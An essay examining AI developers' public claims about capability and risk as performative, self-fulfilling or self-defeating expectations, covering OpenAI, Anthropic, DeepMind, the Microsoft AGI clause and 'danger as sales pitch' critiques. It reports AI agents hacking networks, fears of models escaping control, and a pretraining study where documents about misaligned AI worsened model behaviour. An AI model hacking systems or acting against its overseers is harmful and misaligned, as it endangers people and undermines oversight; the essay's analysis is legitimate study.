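# AI developers' claims about capability and risk as performative expectations

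## Developers' claims and performative statements

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often make public claims about capability and risk. A *capability claim* is about what a developer's AI can do or will be able to do. A *risk claim* is about the harm AI could do, including harm from the developer's own systems. Many of these claims concern the future, so nobody can check them when they are made, but people still act on them. Investors commit money, governments draft rules, and engineers choose employers. Those actions can change the future that the claims were about. Philosophers and sociologists call such statements *performative*. They are harder to judge than a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather.

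On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). When asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, he replied that the term had become overloaded and offered the 2028 goal instead (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation the same day, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the goal alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. One obvious audience for these claims was therefore anyone who might pay for the computers. Another was OpenAI's staff, since Altman called the goals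 the "core thrust of our research program" (Engadget, reprinted in Ammon News, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal, "according to our measurements". This time it addressed the public and the rest of the industry. It wanted an informed debate and a legal duty on every developer to track progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that increasingly drives its own development.

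Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke about AI risk at Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had hacked into networks during the year. Hassabis called the incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said current systems lack the power to do major damage, but bigger hacks could come within a year or two if security does not catch up. He wanted governments and the people who run networks to build better defences. If they do so because of his warning, the warning itself makes the bigger hacks less likely.

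Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes claims about both capability and risk in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay of 26 January 2026. He writes that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He means a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. From that premise he derives five dangers: AI systems with hostile aims of their own, terrorists with expert help from AI, dictators or companies seizing power, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects. Much of the risk claim depends on the capability claim, as Amodei admits. He hopes to convince thinkers, policymakers, companies and citizens. He wants lawmakers to require transparency from developers, keep advanced chips away from autocracies and tax the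 new wealth, and he wants the rich to give away more of theirs. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the intended audience more narrowly, as readers who know the basics but have not thought hard about them, and who will listen because of who is talking.

Developers often make claims about capability and risk together. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), in which he hoped for voluntary slowdowns and called for mandatory safety standards. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). In the text, which Clark reproduces on his website, the signatories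 write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. Claims about risk and capability go together because warning that a system could do great harm implies that it is powerful.

### Describing and doing

The word "performative" comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of language who developed the idea in the 1950s. Someone who remarks that it is raining describes the weather, and the remark is true or false. Someone who apologises, names a ship or offers a bet performs an act by speaking. In Austin's words, quoted in New England Diary, "in saying what I do, I actually perform the action". Such an utterance cannot be false, but it can misfire, as when a passer-by with no authority to name the ship smashes the bottle. Austin later gave up the sharp division between describing and acting,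 because describing is also something people do with words. He instead distinguished the words themselves, the act a speaker performs in uttering them (warning, promising, ordering) and the effect on the listener.

Altman's forecast was not performative by Austin's original standard, under which saying something must also do it, as saying "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet. Forecasting that a research intern would exist by September did not create one. OpenAI's later announcement comes a little closer, because OpenAI had picked the goal, defined the term (a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days) and taken the measurements, all while having a stake in the result. But whether the system can do those tasks does not depend on the announcement.

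Social scientists use the word far more loosely, and some philosophers object. Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, argues that stretching it so far beyond Austin's cases makes it harder to distinguish the many relations between economics and the economy. People on the other side of the argument share some of this worry. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,532 works with the word in their titles. Koray Caliskan, one of the sociologists who did that study, warned in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) that a sharp concept could turn into a vague slogan.

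The objection has merit, because if any statement with a consequence counted as performative, every advertisement would. It is more useful to call a statement performative when it helps bring about or change what it describes. A warning about cyberattacks is performative if it leads hospitals to repair their servers, because this changes the chance of an attack, but not if it only makes the speaker famous.

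The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), before Austin's term "performative" was in circulation. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

An example with invented numbers shows how a rumour that a bank is insolvent can make itself true. Suppose the bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in good loans, which borrowers will repay over several years, so it is solvent with $5 million to spare. When the rumour spreads, the bank pays the first $10 million of withdrawals from its cash. After that it has to sell loans quickly, and buyers who know it is desperate pay perhaps 70 cents on the dollar, so it must sell about $1.43 of loans for every further dollar withdrawn. Once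 depositors have taken out roughly $22 million, the rumour has become true, because the remaining loans no longer cover the remaining deposits even if every borrower pays in full. If everybody runs, the bank can raise $66.5 million from its loans, and with the cash it can pay back $76.5 million of the $100 million. The last depositors in the queue lose their savings. Anyone who expects the others to run should therefore run too, even if they believe the loans are good.

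Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that start out false. It is more convenient to drop that condition and call a statement *self-fulfilling* if believing it makes it more likely to come true, and *self-defeating* if believing it makes it less likely. Merton called the self-defeating kind a "suicidal prophecy".

In the bank example, depositors can make the rumour true just by withdrawing about a fifth of the money. Investors who are confident in AI can fund chips and staff, but however confident they are, a machine will be intelligent only if the engineering works.

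### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist MacKenzie (2006) asked how far economists' theories of finance had shaped the markets they described. His best-known case is the Black–Scholes formula of 1973, which gives a price for an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Traders in Chicago took printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the exchange floor, where they bought options priced below the formula's value and sold those priced above it. Over the next few years, market prices moved closer to the formula's. MacKenzie did not think every theory affects markets this way, so he distinguished degrees of influence.

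*Generic* performativity means only that people use a model. OpenAI, for example, sorted its coding agents' work using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. OpenAI gives no sign that the scheme changed how its researchers worked.

Performativity is *effective* when using the model affects what happens. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have hacking abilities that its own safety rules class as critical, and it confined work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week the computing it allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Its researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, whose share rose by 17.2 percent. This offset about 85 percent of the drop, which implies that total computing fell by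 only about 2 percent. The finding about risk led OpenAI to reallocate a lot of computing, mostly to other models, but did not change Astra's hacking ability.

In MacKenzie's most demanding grade of performativity, called *Barnesian* after the sociologist Barry Barnes, the use of a model makes the world more like the model. The nearest AI example is the belief in scaling, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers train it with more computing power. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI embraced this idea around 2017. As a result, it sought much more computing power than it had planned and steered its research toward a few directions that could use it. A company that does this is likely to find that its progress depends on computing power, partly because it has put less into everything else.

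The link between computing power and performance may simply be a fact about neural networks, in which case OpenAI's belief explains why it acquired the computers but not why they improved performance. A theoretical model can also come to fit the world better because someone has revised the model, which does not involve performativity. Lockwood, commenting on Amodei's picture of smooth progress, compares scaling laws to Moore's law, a rule of thumb about growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which people kept alive by reinterpreting it.

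Amodei suggests that science fiction in which AI turns on humanity could push a model toward rebellion, because developers include such stories in the text they train models on. This would be an unusual case of Barnesian performativity, since the prediction could help bring itself about through the training data without anyone believing it. He offers this as one example of what could go wrong, not as a finding.

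*Counterperformativity* occurs when using a model makes the world less like the model. Option prices moved away from the Black–Scholes formula after the stock market crash of 1987, and MacKenzie considers whether trading strategies built on the same theory had made the crash worse. Hassabis's warning could be an example in AI. If companies and governments spend the next year securing their networks because he alarmed them, and no large hack follows, his forecast will have failed because people listened, though to outsiders it will look like a false alarm. A risk claim can also help make itself true. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who think nothing will help do nothing.

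### True claims and interested speakers

A performative claim can also be true. Altman's goal of an AI research intern organised people's work, and OpenAI may be right that it has reached that goal. Early in 2025 Amodei forecast that within months AI would write up to 90 percent of code. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judges that this proved largely right for Anthropic and wrong for software in general. We would expect this pattern if a chief executive can make a forecast come true at his own company, but it would also appear if Anthropic had simply adopted early what everyone else will adopt later.

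A developer's statements can be both sincere and self-interested. Kahn points out that Anthropic's safety work has made its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers like. He therefore reads Amodei's essay as both a marketing message and a call to action, and adds that this does not make Amodei insincere. Quartz was more critical, calling the essay a positioning statement by a man who begs for restraints on a race he is helping to lead. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year in which it spoke up for AI regulation and export controls. He means that candour did not hurt the company, though a critic could reply that it helped. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that when Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, it had just raised $65 billion and was filing papers with the US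 securities regulator that same week.

Amodei would have had reason to publish the essay whether he was sincere or cynical, so its publication is weak evidence of what he or anyone else at Anthropic believes. Better evidence comes from occasions when people's beliefs and interests favor different actions.

Sociologists who study technological expectations hold that developers' claims help to build the technology, because a general promise turns into specific tasks that people feel obliged to carry out. Critics of the industry hold that talk of danger is marketing, since a product that could end the world sounds very powerful. Others, including the AI researcher David Krueger, hold that the warnings are sincere. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these fears are decades older than the companies, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a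 product (testimony on openparliament.ca).

One person could hold parts of all three views, but they lead to different expectations about the evidence. If warnings of danger help sell AI, companies should attract money after warnings as well as after promises. A company that investors can sue for misleading them has reason to include a sincere fear in its official filings, but little reason to include a warning that is only a sales pitch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all called in writing for rules on the most advanced AI, so the test is whether developers still support a rule when it goes against their own interests. Public trust is another test, because a sales pitch works poorly if it makes people more hostile to the product. Sincere and well-informed speakers should also be right more often than promoters, though scoring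 their forecasts needs care when the forecaster controls a budget that can affect the outcome.

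## The view that expectations build technologies

People who develop a new technology have to commit money and years of work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so they rely on what they expect and what they think others expect. Since the 1990s, a group of mostly European sociologists has studied these expectations as causes of technological change, not just as forecasts that turn out right or wrong. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". An expectation can affect how money is spent now, whether or not it later proves accurate.

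### How a promise becomes an obligation

Harro van Lente described the central mechanism, the *promise-requirement cycle*, in his dissertation *Promising Technology* (1993). The cycle starts with a promise so general that many people can want it, such as cheap clean water from better filters. If funders find the promise plausible, they give its supporters money and don't expect a profit for some time. The supporters then have to turn the promise into requirements, such as a filter that passes a set number of litres an hour and lasts a year without clogging. Building that filter was once an option, but the engineers are now obliged to deliver it to their funders. Rival laboratories that have heard the promise worry about falling behind if they ignore it. Later the funders compare the results with the requirements. Good results lead to a bigger promise and more money, but poor results need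 not end the cycle, because the supporters can blame a missing part, perhaps a better polymer, and make that the next requirement.

The people involved don't have to believe the expectations. A manager who doubts the filter will still pay for research on it if she thinks her competitors are about to.

Van Lente and Arie Rip studied a real case in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). Engineers had long used membranes, thin sheets that let some substances through and hold others back, for jobs as unrelated as desalinating water and cleaning blood. Grouping these uses under the name "membrane technology" let promoters promise a whole field, and public funding followed. Researchers then had a reason to present their own work as part of the field, which helped turn the promise into an actual field. In another 1998 paper, van Lente and Rip called expectations structures "to be filled in by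 agency", meaning that a shared expectation outlines roles, such as supplier of better membranes, before anyone has taken them up.

Nik Brown and Mike Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, added that people argue about new promises by recalling the old ones that suit them. In AI, critics bring up the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding collapsed after promises failed, while supporters bring up the sceptics who doubted that a computer would ever beat a chess champion.

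### Legitimacy, direction and coordination

Van Lente later sorted the effects of expectations into three functions. Expectations provide *legitimacy*, a reason to fund work that has no results yet. They provide *direction* by helping researchers choose among many possible lines of work. They also allow *coordination* between organisations that cannot give each other orders.

All three are easy to find in AI. When OpenAI took Microsoft's investment in 2019, it justified its need for capital by pointing to the increasingly powerful systems it expected to build. Its belief in scaling then steered its research toward methods that could use more computing power. By October 2025 it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to OpenAI (2025). Orders of that size let Microsoft plan data centres for models that have not yet been built.

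Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that firms worked to meet. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He projected that it would rise from roughly 64 to 65,000 by 1975, which is ten doublings. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. A chip factory needs printing machines, chemicals and design software from separate companies, which each have to start work years ahead. If one company finishes early, it has nobody to sell to, and if it finishes late, it holds up the rest.

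From the 1990s the American chip industry, and later an international group, published roadmaps that turned Moore's curve into tables of the feature sizes and tolerances manufacturers would need in each coming year. The compilers coloured a cell red where nobody yet knew how to meet the requirement, so suppliers could see where research was most urgent.

Transistor counts kept roughly to the schedule for decades. It is hard to say how much the roadmaps contributed, since there was no second chip industry without them for comparison. The roadmaps also projected that processor clock speeds would rise every year. Firms wanted the extra speed just as much as the extra transistors, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

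### Hype, promise, vision, imaginary, bubble

Writers on AI often use "hype" for any large claim about the future, which conflates several different things. A promise, such as Altman's goal of a research intern by September 2026, identifies a problem and a path to solving it. A vision is a picture of a desirable society, with no particular path and often no date. A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a vision that institutions have adopted and perform in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term to describe how whole nations picture their technological futures. Hype is a surge of attention and inflated claims, and it can accompany any of these. It comes and goes much faster than an imaginary, and less regularly than the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" chart suggests. In a bubble, prices rise far above what the assets are worth and then usually crash. Bubbles need hype, but hype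 can also fade quietly or settle down as the technology starts to work.

In *Ask Me Anything!*, Bareis defines hype more harshly, as the emotional staging of a future that its promoters exaggerate for their own advantage. He sees these promoters as indifferent to the truth rather than lying. He reconstructs the excitement over ChatGPT from chatbot makers' websites, remarks by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. His definition may well describe some people, but it requires showing that claims are exaggerated before calling them hype, and in November 2022 nobody could show whether they were. The neutral definition is more useful for judging claims whose truth is still open.

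Somewhat inflated expectations may even help. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often start ambitious projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions they would never have looked for. Projects rescued this way get more attention than those that were not, so his argument may seem stronger than it is.

### Promises too distant to check

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, are a special case of hype, which he calls *deep hype*. Deep hype involves promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nothing that happens now can refute it, and money and attention keep coming. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon arrives or fails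 to. He attributes the persistence of deep hype to disagreement about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would earn money, and to uncertainty about its effects on government, the economy, international relations, ethics and human survival. He argues that this vagueness helps promoters because investors with quite different hopes can all support AGI.

His evidence is "a series of statements and documents" from prominent figures in AI. These quotations show that people made such statements and that the statements fit a pattern, but not how typical they are or whether investors believed them. He says, for example, that shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles. Testing that would require comparing all the dated forecasts with the funding rounds, including the forecasts that moved when nobody was raising money. This kind of argument also depends on the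 order of events, which he gets wrong in one case. He places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but the letter dates from 22 March.

He also writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", but his own examples suggest otherwise. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In June 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. The comparison is rough because the two men were making different kinds of forecast. Still, the expected date slipped by about two years in 14 years, so the wait shrank from 17 years to five.

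The events of 2026 also count against the claim that nobody can check these promises. Altman's promised research intern was due in September, and although OpenAI measured the result itself, the promise could at least be measured. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code also came due, and outsiders could check it separately for Anthropic and for the software industry. In a clip played in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), Elon Musk expects AI to be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, a forecast with a clear date, although "smarter" is vague.

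Deep hype fits other claims better. Altman's prediction that the price of many goods will "eventually" fall dramatically has no deadline. Amodei's 2024 remark that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" cannot be proven wrong in 2026, because "as early as" allows any later date. "AGI" is still too vague a term for predictions about it to be scored. Forecasters can check the dated milestones and should give much less weight to the rest.

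The critics also make checkable forecasts. In the interview with Hendrix, Belsunces Gonçalves says AI is incapable of delivering the promised profit. If he can know this, the promise of profit has always been checkable.

### What two chief executives' essays have in common

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each author distances himself from hype, or at least concedes that there are risks, before making enormous claims. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history rather than something particular companies have decided to build. Altman, for example, reduces decades of contested research and investment to the words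 "deep learning worked". Each admits some risks without letting them change his conclusion. And each describes a future that requires companies like his own, but hardly mentions his company. Since two competitors would normally want to sound different, Barkett concludes that the firms' position shapes the rhetoric, and not just their leaders' personalities.

Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how word choices construct authority. The method is good at showing how a text does this, but Barkett is explicit that it cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Comparing two essays also cannot separate the possible causes of their resemblance. Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of it. Shared belief could too, because if both men thought AGI was coming soon and would be enormously important, they would probably write about it in similar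 ways. A comparison with essays by AI researchers who have no company to promote would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of Barkett's readings are also open to dispute. Amodei lists five things that would slow even a very intelligent AI, such as the speed of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett treats the list as a device that makes the optimism look calculated, but the limits do affect Amodei's conclusion. They give him a reason to guess that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, rather than 1,000. His January 2026 essay is a bigger difficulty for Barkett, because Amodei held the same job when he wrote its 20,000 words on five dangers, so being a chief executive evidently doesn't limit him to one kind of essay.

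### The AGI clause

For several years the promise of AGI was also a clause in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the clause's history closely follows van Lente's cycle. Willison (2026) collected its wording at each stage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

OpenAI made the general promise in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to making it benefit everyone. In 2019, OpenAI needed capital for computers and chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The term "AGI" now marked a commercial boundary. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, but that OpenAI's board could move to end that access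 by deciding that the AI could outsmart humans.

Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported the following year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This turned a promise about what machines could do into a financial requirement. The requirement still left room for argument, because someone would have to judge whether the systems could generate the profits before they had done so.

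The deal also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Contract terms about a technology that did not exist thus restricted what one of the world's largest companies could build. In its account of the next revision, Fortune (2025) noted that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

That revision came on 28 October 2025 and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and cover models built after AGI, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. Nine days later, its head of consumer AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a superintelligence team. OpenAI still had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual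 definition had not changed.

The latest revision, of 27 April 2026, gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The revenue payments run through 2030, up to a cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison interprets it as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

Vagueness about AGI helped in 2019, when the companies could agree without settling what the term meant. It became a liability once billions of dollars depended on the definition. They tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally replaced the arrival of AGI with calendar dates. Deep hype would instead predict that they would protect a vague term that was so useful for raising money. The promise of AGI was performative in MacKenzie's "effective" sense, because it changed who could do which research. There's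 no sign that it brought AGI closer, and it may have delayed it by holding Microsoft back.

### Expecting a race

Microsoft's new team added a competitor to what developers often describe as a race. Believing that there is a race can help create one, but only under certain conditions. An example with invented numbers illustrates these conditions.

Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing. Each values the outcome at 4 if both are cautious, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it is cautious while the other races. Let *p* be the probability one developer assigns to the other being cautious. Caution is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so caution is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Two developers who expect each other to be cautious will therefore both be cautious, and two who expect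 each other to race will both race, so their expectations come true in either case.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, racing becomes worth 2 + 3*p*, which is one point more than caution whatever *p* is. The developers will then race even if they trust each other completely, so talk of a race only describes what they would do anyway.

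Developers' public statements do not show which of these situations they are in. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman want the laboratories to set a joint ceiling on how intelligent their systems may become, and to raise it only once the necessary safeguards are in place. This proposal is consistent with both situations, because with either set of numbers both developers prefer joint caution (4) to a joint race (2) and would gain from a binding agreement. A credible public commitment might be enough to make the agreement work in the first case, because it raises *p*, but in the second somebody has to enforce the rules. Better evidence would be whether a developer slowed down or pulled ahead when it had good reason to think its rivals were slowing down.

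### Training on the forecast

Expectations can affect AI through its training text, a channel that most technologies lack. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text, including forecasts, news stories and fiction about AI, whereas news coverage does not change a genome or a nanoparticle. If much of the training text describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power, a model that has to write as "an AI" may draw on those descriptions. Amodei raised this possibility about science fiction. The training text presumably also includes developers' own risk claims.

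Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. The effects weakened but persisted after the second stage of training, in which developers normally teach a model to be a helpful assistant.

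Because the researchers controlled the training text, their experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a collection of quotations. It does not show how much the ordinary mix of newspaper articles and company warnings affects the largest commercial models, which are far bigger and go through far more of the second kind of training. The result also suggests that developers worried about the influence of gloomy text can easily counter it by adding better examples, without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.

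### Two objections

Belief cannot make an impossible device work. The blood-testing company Theranos went through most of van Lente's cycle: a general promise, more than $700 million from investors, and a contract with a pharmacy chain that turned the promise into a specification. Its machine still could not reliably run the promised range of tests on a few drops of blood. Sociologists of expectations can accept this, because they hold that expectations influence which of the possible devices people build, how soon, and who builds them. A forecaster should allow for this effect when estimating dates, but it does not help determine whether a particular device is possible.

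The objection about prediction is harder to answer. The theory can describe a promise that comes true as expectations building the technology, one that fails as hype followed by disappointment, and one that promoters change as the cycle repeating. A theory that fits every outcome predicts very little. Case studies add to the problem when researchers pick technologies already famous for their promises, because the technologies that get the most attention aren't always the most important. In the 1980s, newspapers covered industrial robots heavily, while programmable logic controllers, the plain computers that run factory machinery, got little attention but arguably changed factories more.

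The view becomes testable if it includes a claim about timing. If expectations build technologies, money and effort should arrive before good results do, and technologies with similar prospects but different amounts of attention should develop at different speeds. The evidence on timing from AI is mixed. Developers have spent heavily on models they had not yet built, but they did so after seeing earlier models improve. Belsunces Gonçalves himself notes that OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling, which suggested that larger models perform better, and then ChatGPT's success strengthened belief in AGI. He says this "blurred the line between fiction and fact". A simpler reading is that people saw evidence and revised their expectations.

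In 2012, three people at the University of Toronto convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks by winning an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Most of the large investments in the method came afterwards. But the graphics cards were so cheap and fast partly because chipmakers had spent decades keeping to Moore's schedule.

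## The view that danger is a sales pitch

Sociologists of expectations mostly studied promises, but warnings can also attract money and attention. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). If a company boasts that its software can control what people want, a critic who then warns the public about mind control has accepted the boast without evidence and helped to spread it.

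Vinsel was complaining about people outside the companies, such as academics and documentary makers. Seymour and others now apply his word to warnings from the companies' own staff. Unlike outsiders, who are merely gullible if they repeat an inflated claim, these staff may know that it is inflated.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies, described AGI as a myth with a "market-boosting function", because investors keep paying for computing power that only a few companies can afford while AGI seems close. It argued that talk of extinction often has the same effect by making flawed systems look all-powerful. As evidence that AGI is not close, it cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. The survey reflects expert opinion in early 2025, and a system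 can be both flawed and powerful, as the AI agents that hacked into outside networks in 2026 were.

The argument became much more prominent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball writes that these warnings were not new and wonders why a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic. Within a week Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Critics replied that such warnings advertise the product, distract from present harms or help large companies capture their regulators. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one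 and reject the others.

### Danger as advertising

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, jokes that software able to wipe out civilisation can surely manage a few work emails. He adds that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful to justify the capital investors give them. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that stories of rogue AI agents generate press coverage and impress investors.

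Warning of danger works as a sales pitch only if people infer that a dangerous product is a powerful one and want that power. The extra sales or investment must also outweigh whatever the company loses by frightening people. Tobacco companies evidently thought fear would cost them more than it earned, since they spent decades denying that cigarettes were dangerous. Weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because people buy them for their ability to do harm.

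But only some dangers imply that a model is useful. A model that could help a terrorist design a virus must know a lot of biology, and a drug company might well pay for that knowledge. A model that might escape its owners' control, however, has a serious defect, and few people would trust it with their email. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about loss of control, which is worse for sales than the virus risk.

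Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other commercials he mentions encourage viewers to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So when companies pay for the message, they seem to sell AI as helpful. The argument that warnings of danger serve as advertising is more plausible for investors, who may care more about how large the market will become than about a defect they expect the company to fix.

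### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was pushing aside harms that exist today, such as armies' use of AI systems to kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The report also lists mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres among the subjects that companies would rather avoid. Marx considers the environmental threat greater than the one from rogue AI.

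People who make this argument don't necessarily think AI is safe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but thinks a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Vinsel made a related complaint about scholars in a 2024 essay. According to a summary in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he argues that academics who publicly deplore technology's harms often choose to study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet.

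The AI Now Institute is also concerned about who counts as an expert. Nurses know what happens when a hospital introduces AI, and parents have reason to object to facial recognition in their children's classrooms. When the subject changes to AGI, only technologists seem qualified to speak. Ball reports that the linguist Emily Bender had a similar worry about who the news coverage presented as experts.

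All of this assumes that attention is limited, so that people who worry more about extinction worry less about surveillance. Attention might be limited in this way on a newspaper's front page or during a day in Congress. But worrying about one danger can also make people worry more about others, and only experiments or surveys can show which effect is larger.

The hacking incidents of 2026 complicate this argument. The Associated Press lists them among the subjects that talk of extinction draws attention away from, but they are also some of the best evidence for people who fear losing control of AI. Hassabis used them this way in Dublin when he called them early warning shots, so his concern about a future danger drew attention to a present one.

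### Rules that only large firms can afford

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the resulting state rules were damaging start-ups.

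Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, sets out the reasoning in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require audits by outside evaluators, and an audit costs roughly the same for a company of any size. At $5 million, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Liability for harm, by contrast, usually costs more for a company with more users. Erickson points out that Amodei asks for audits in his essay but doesn't mention product liability. He also quotes Sacks's complaint that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

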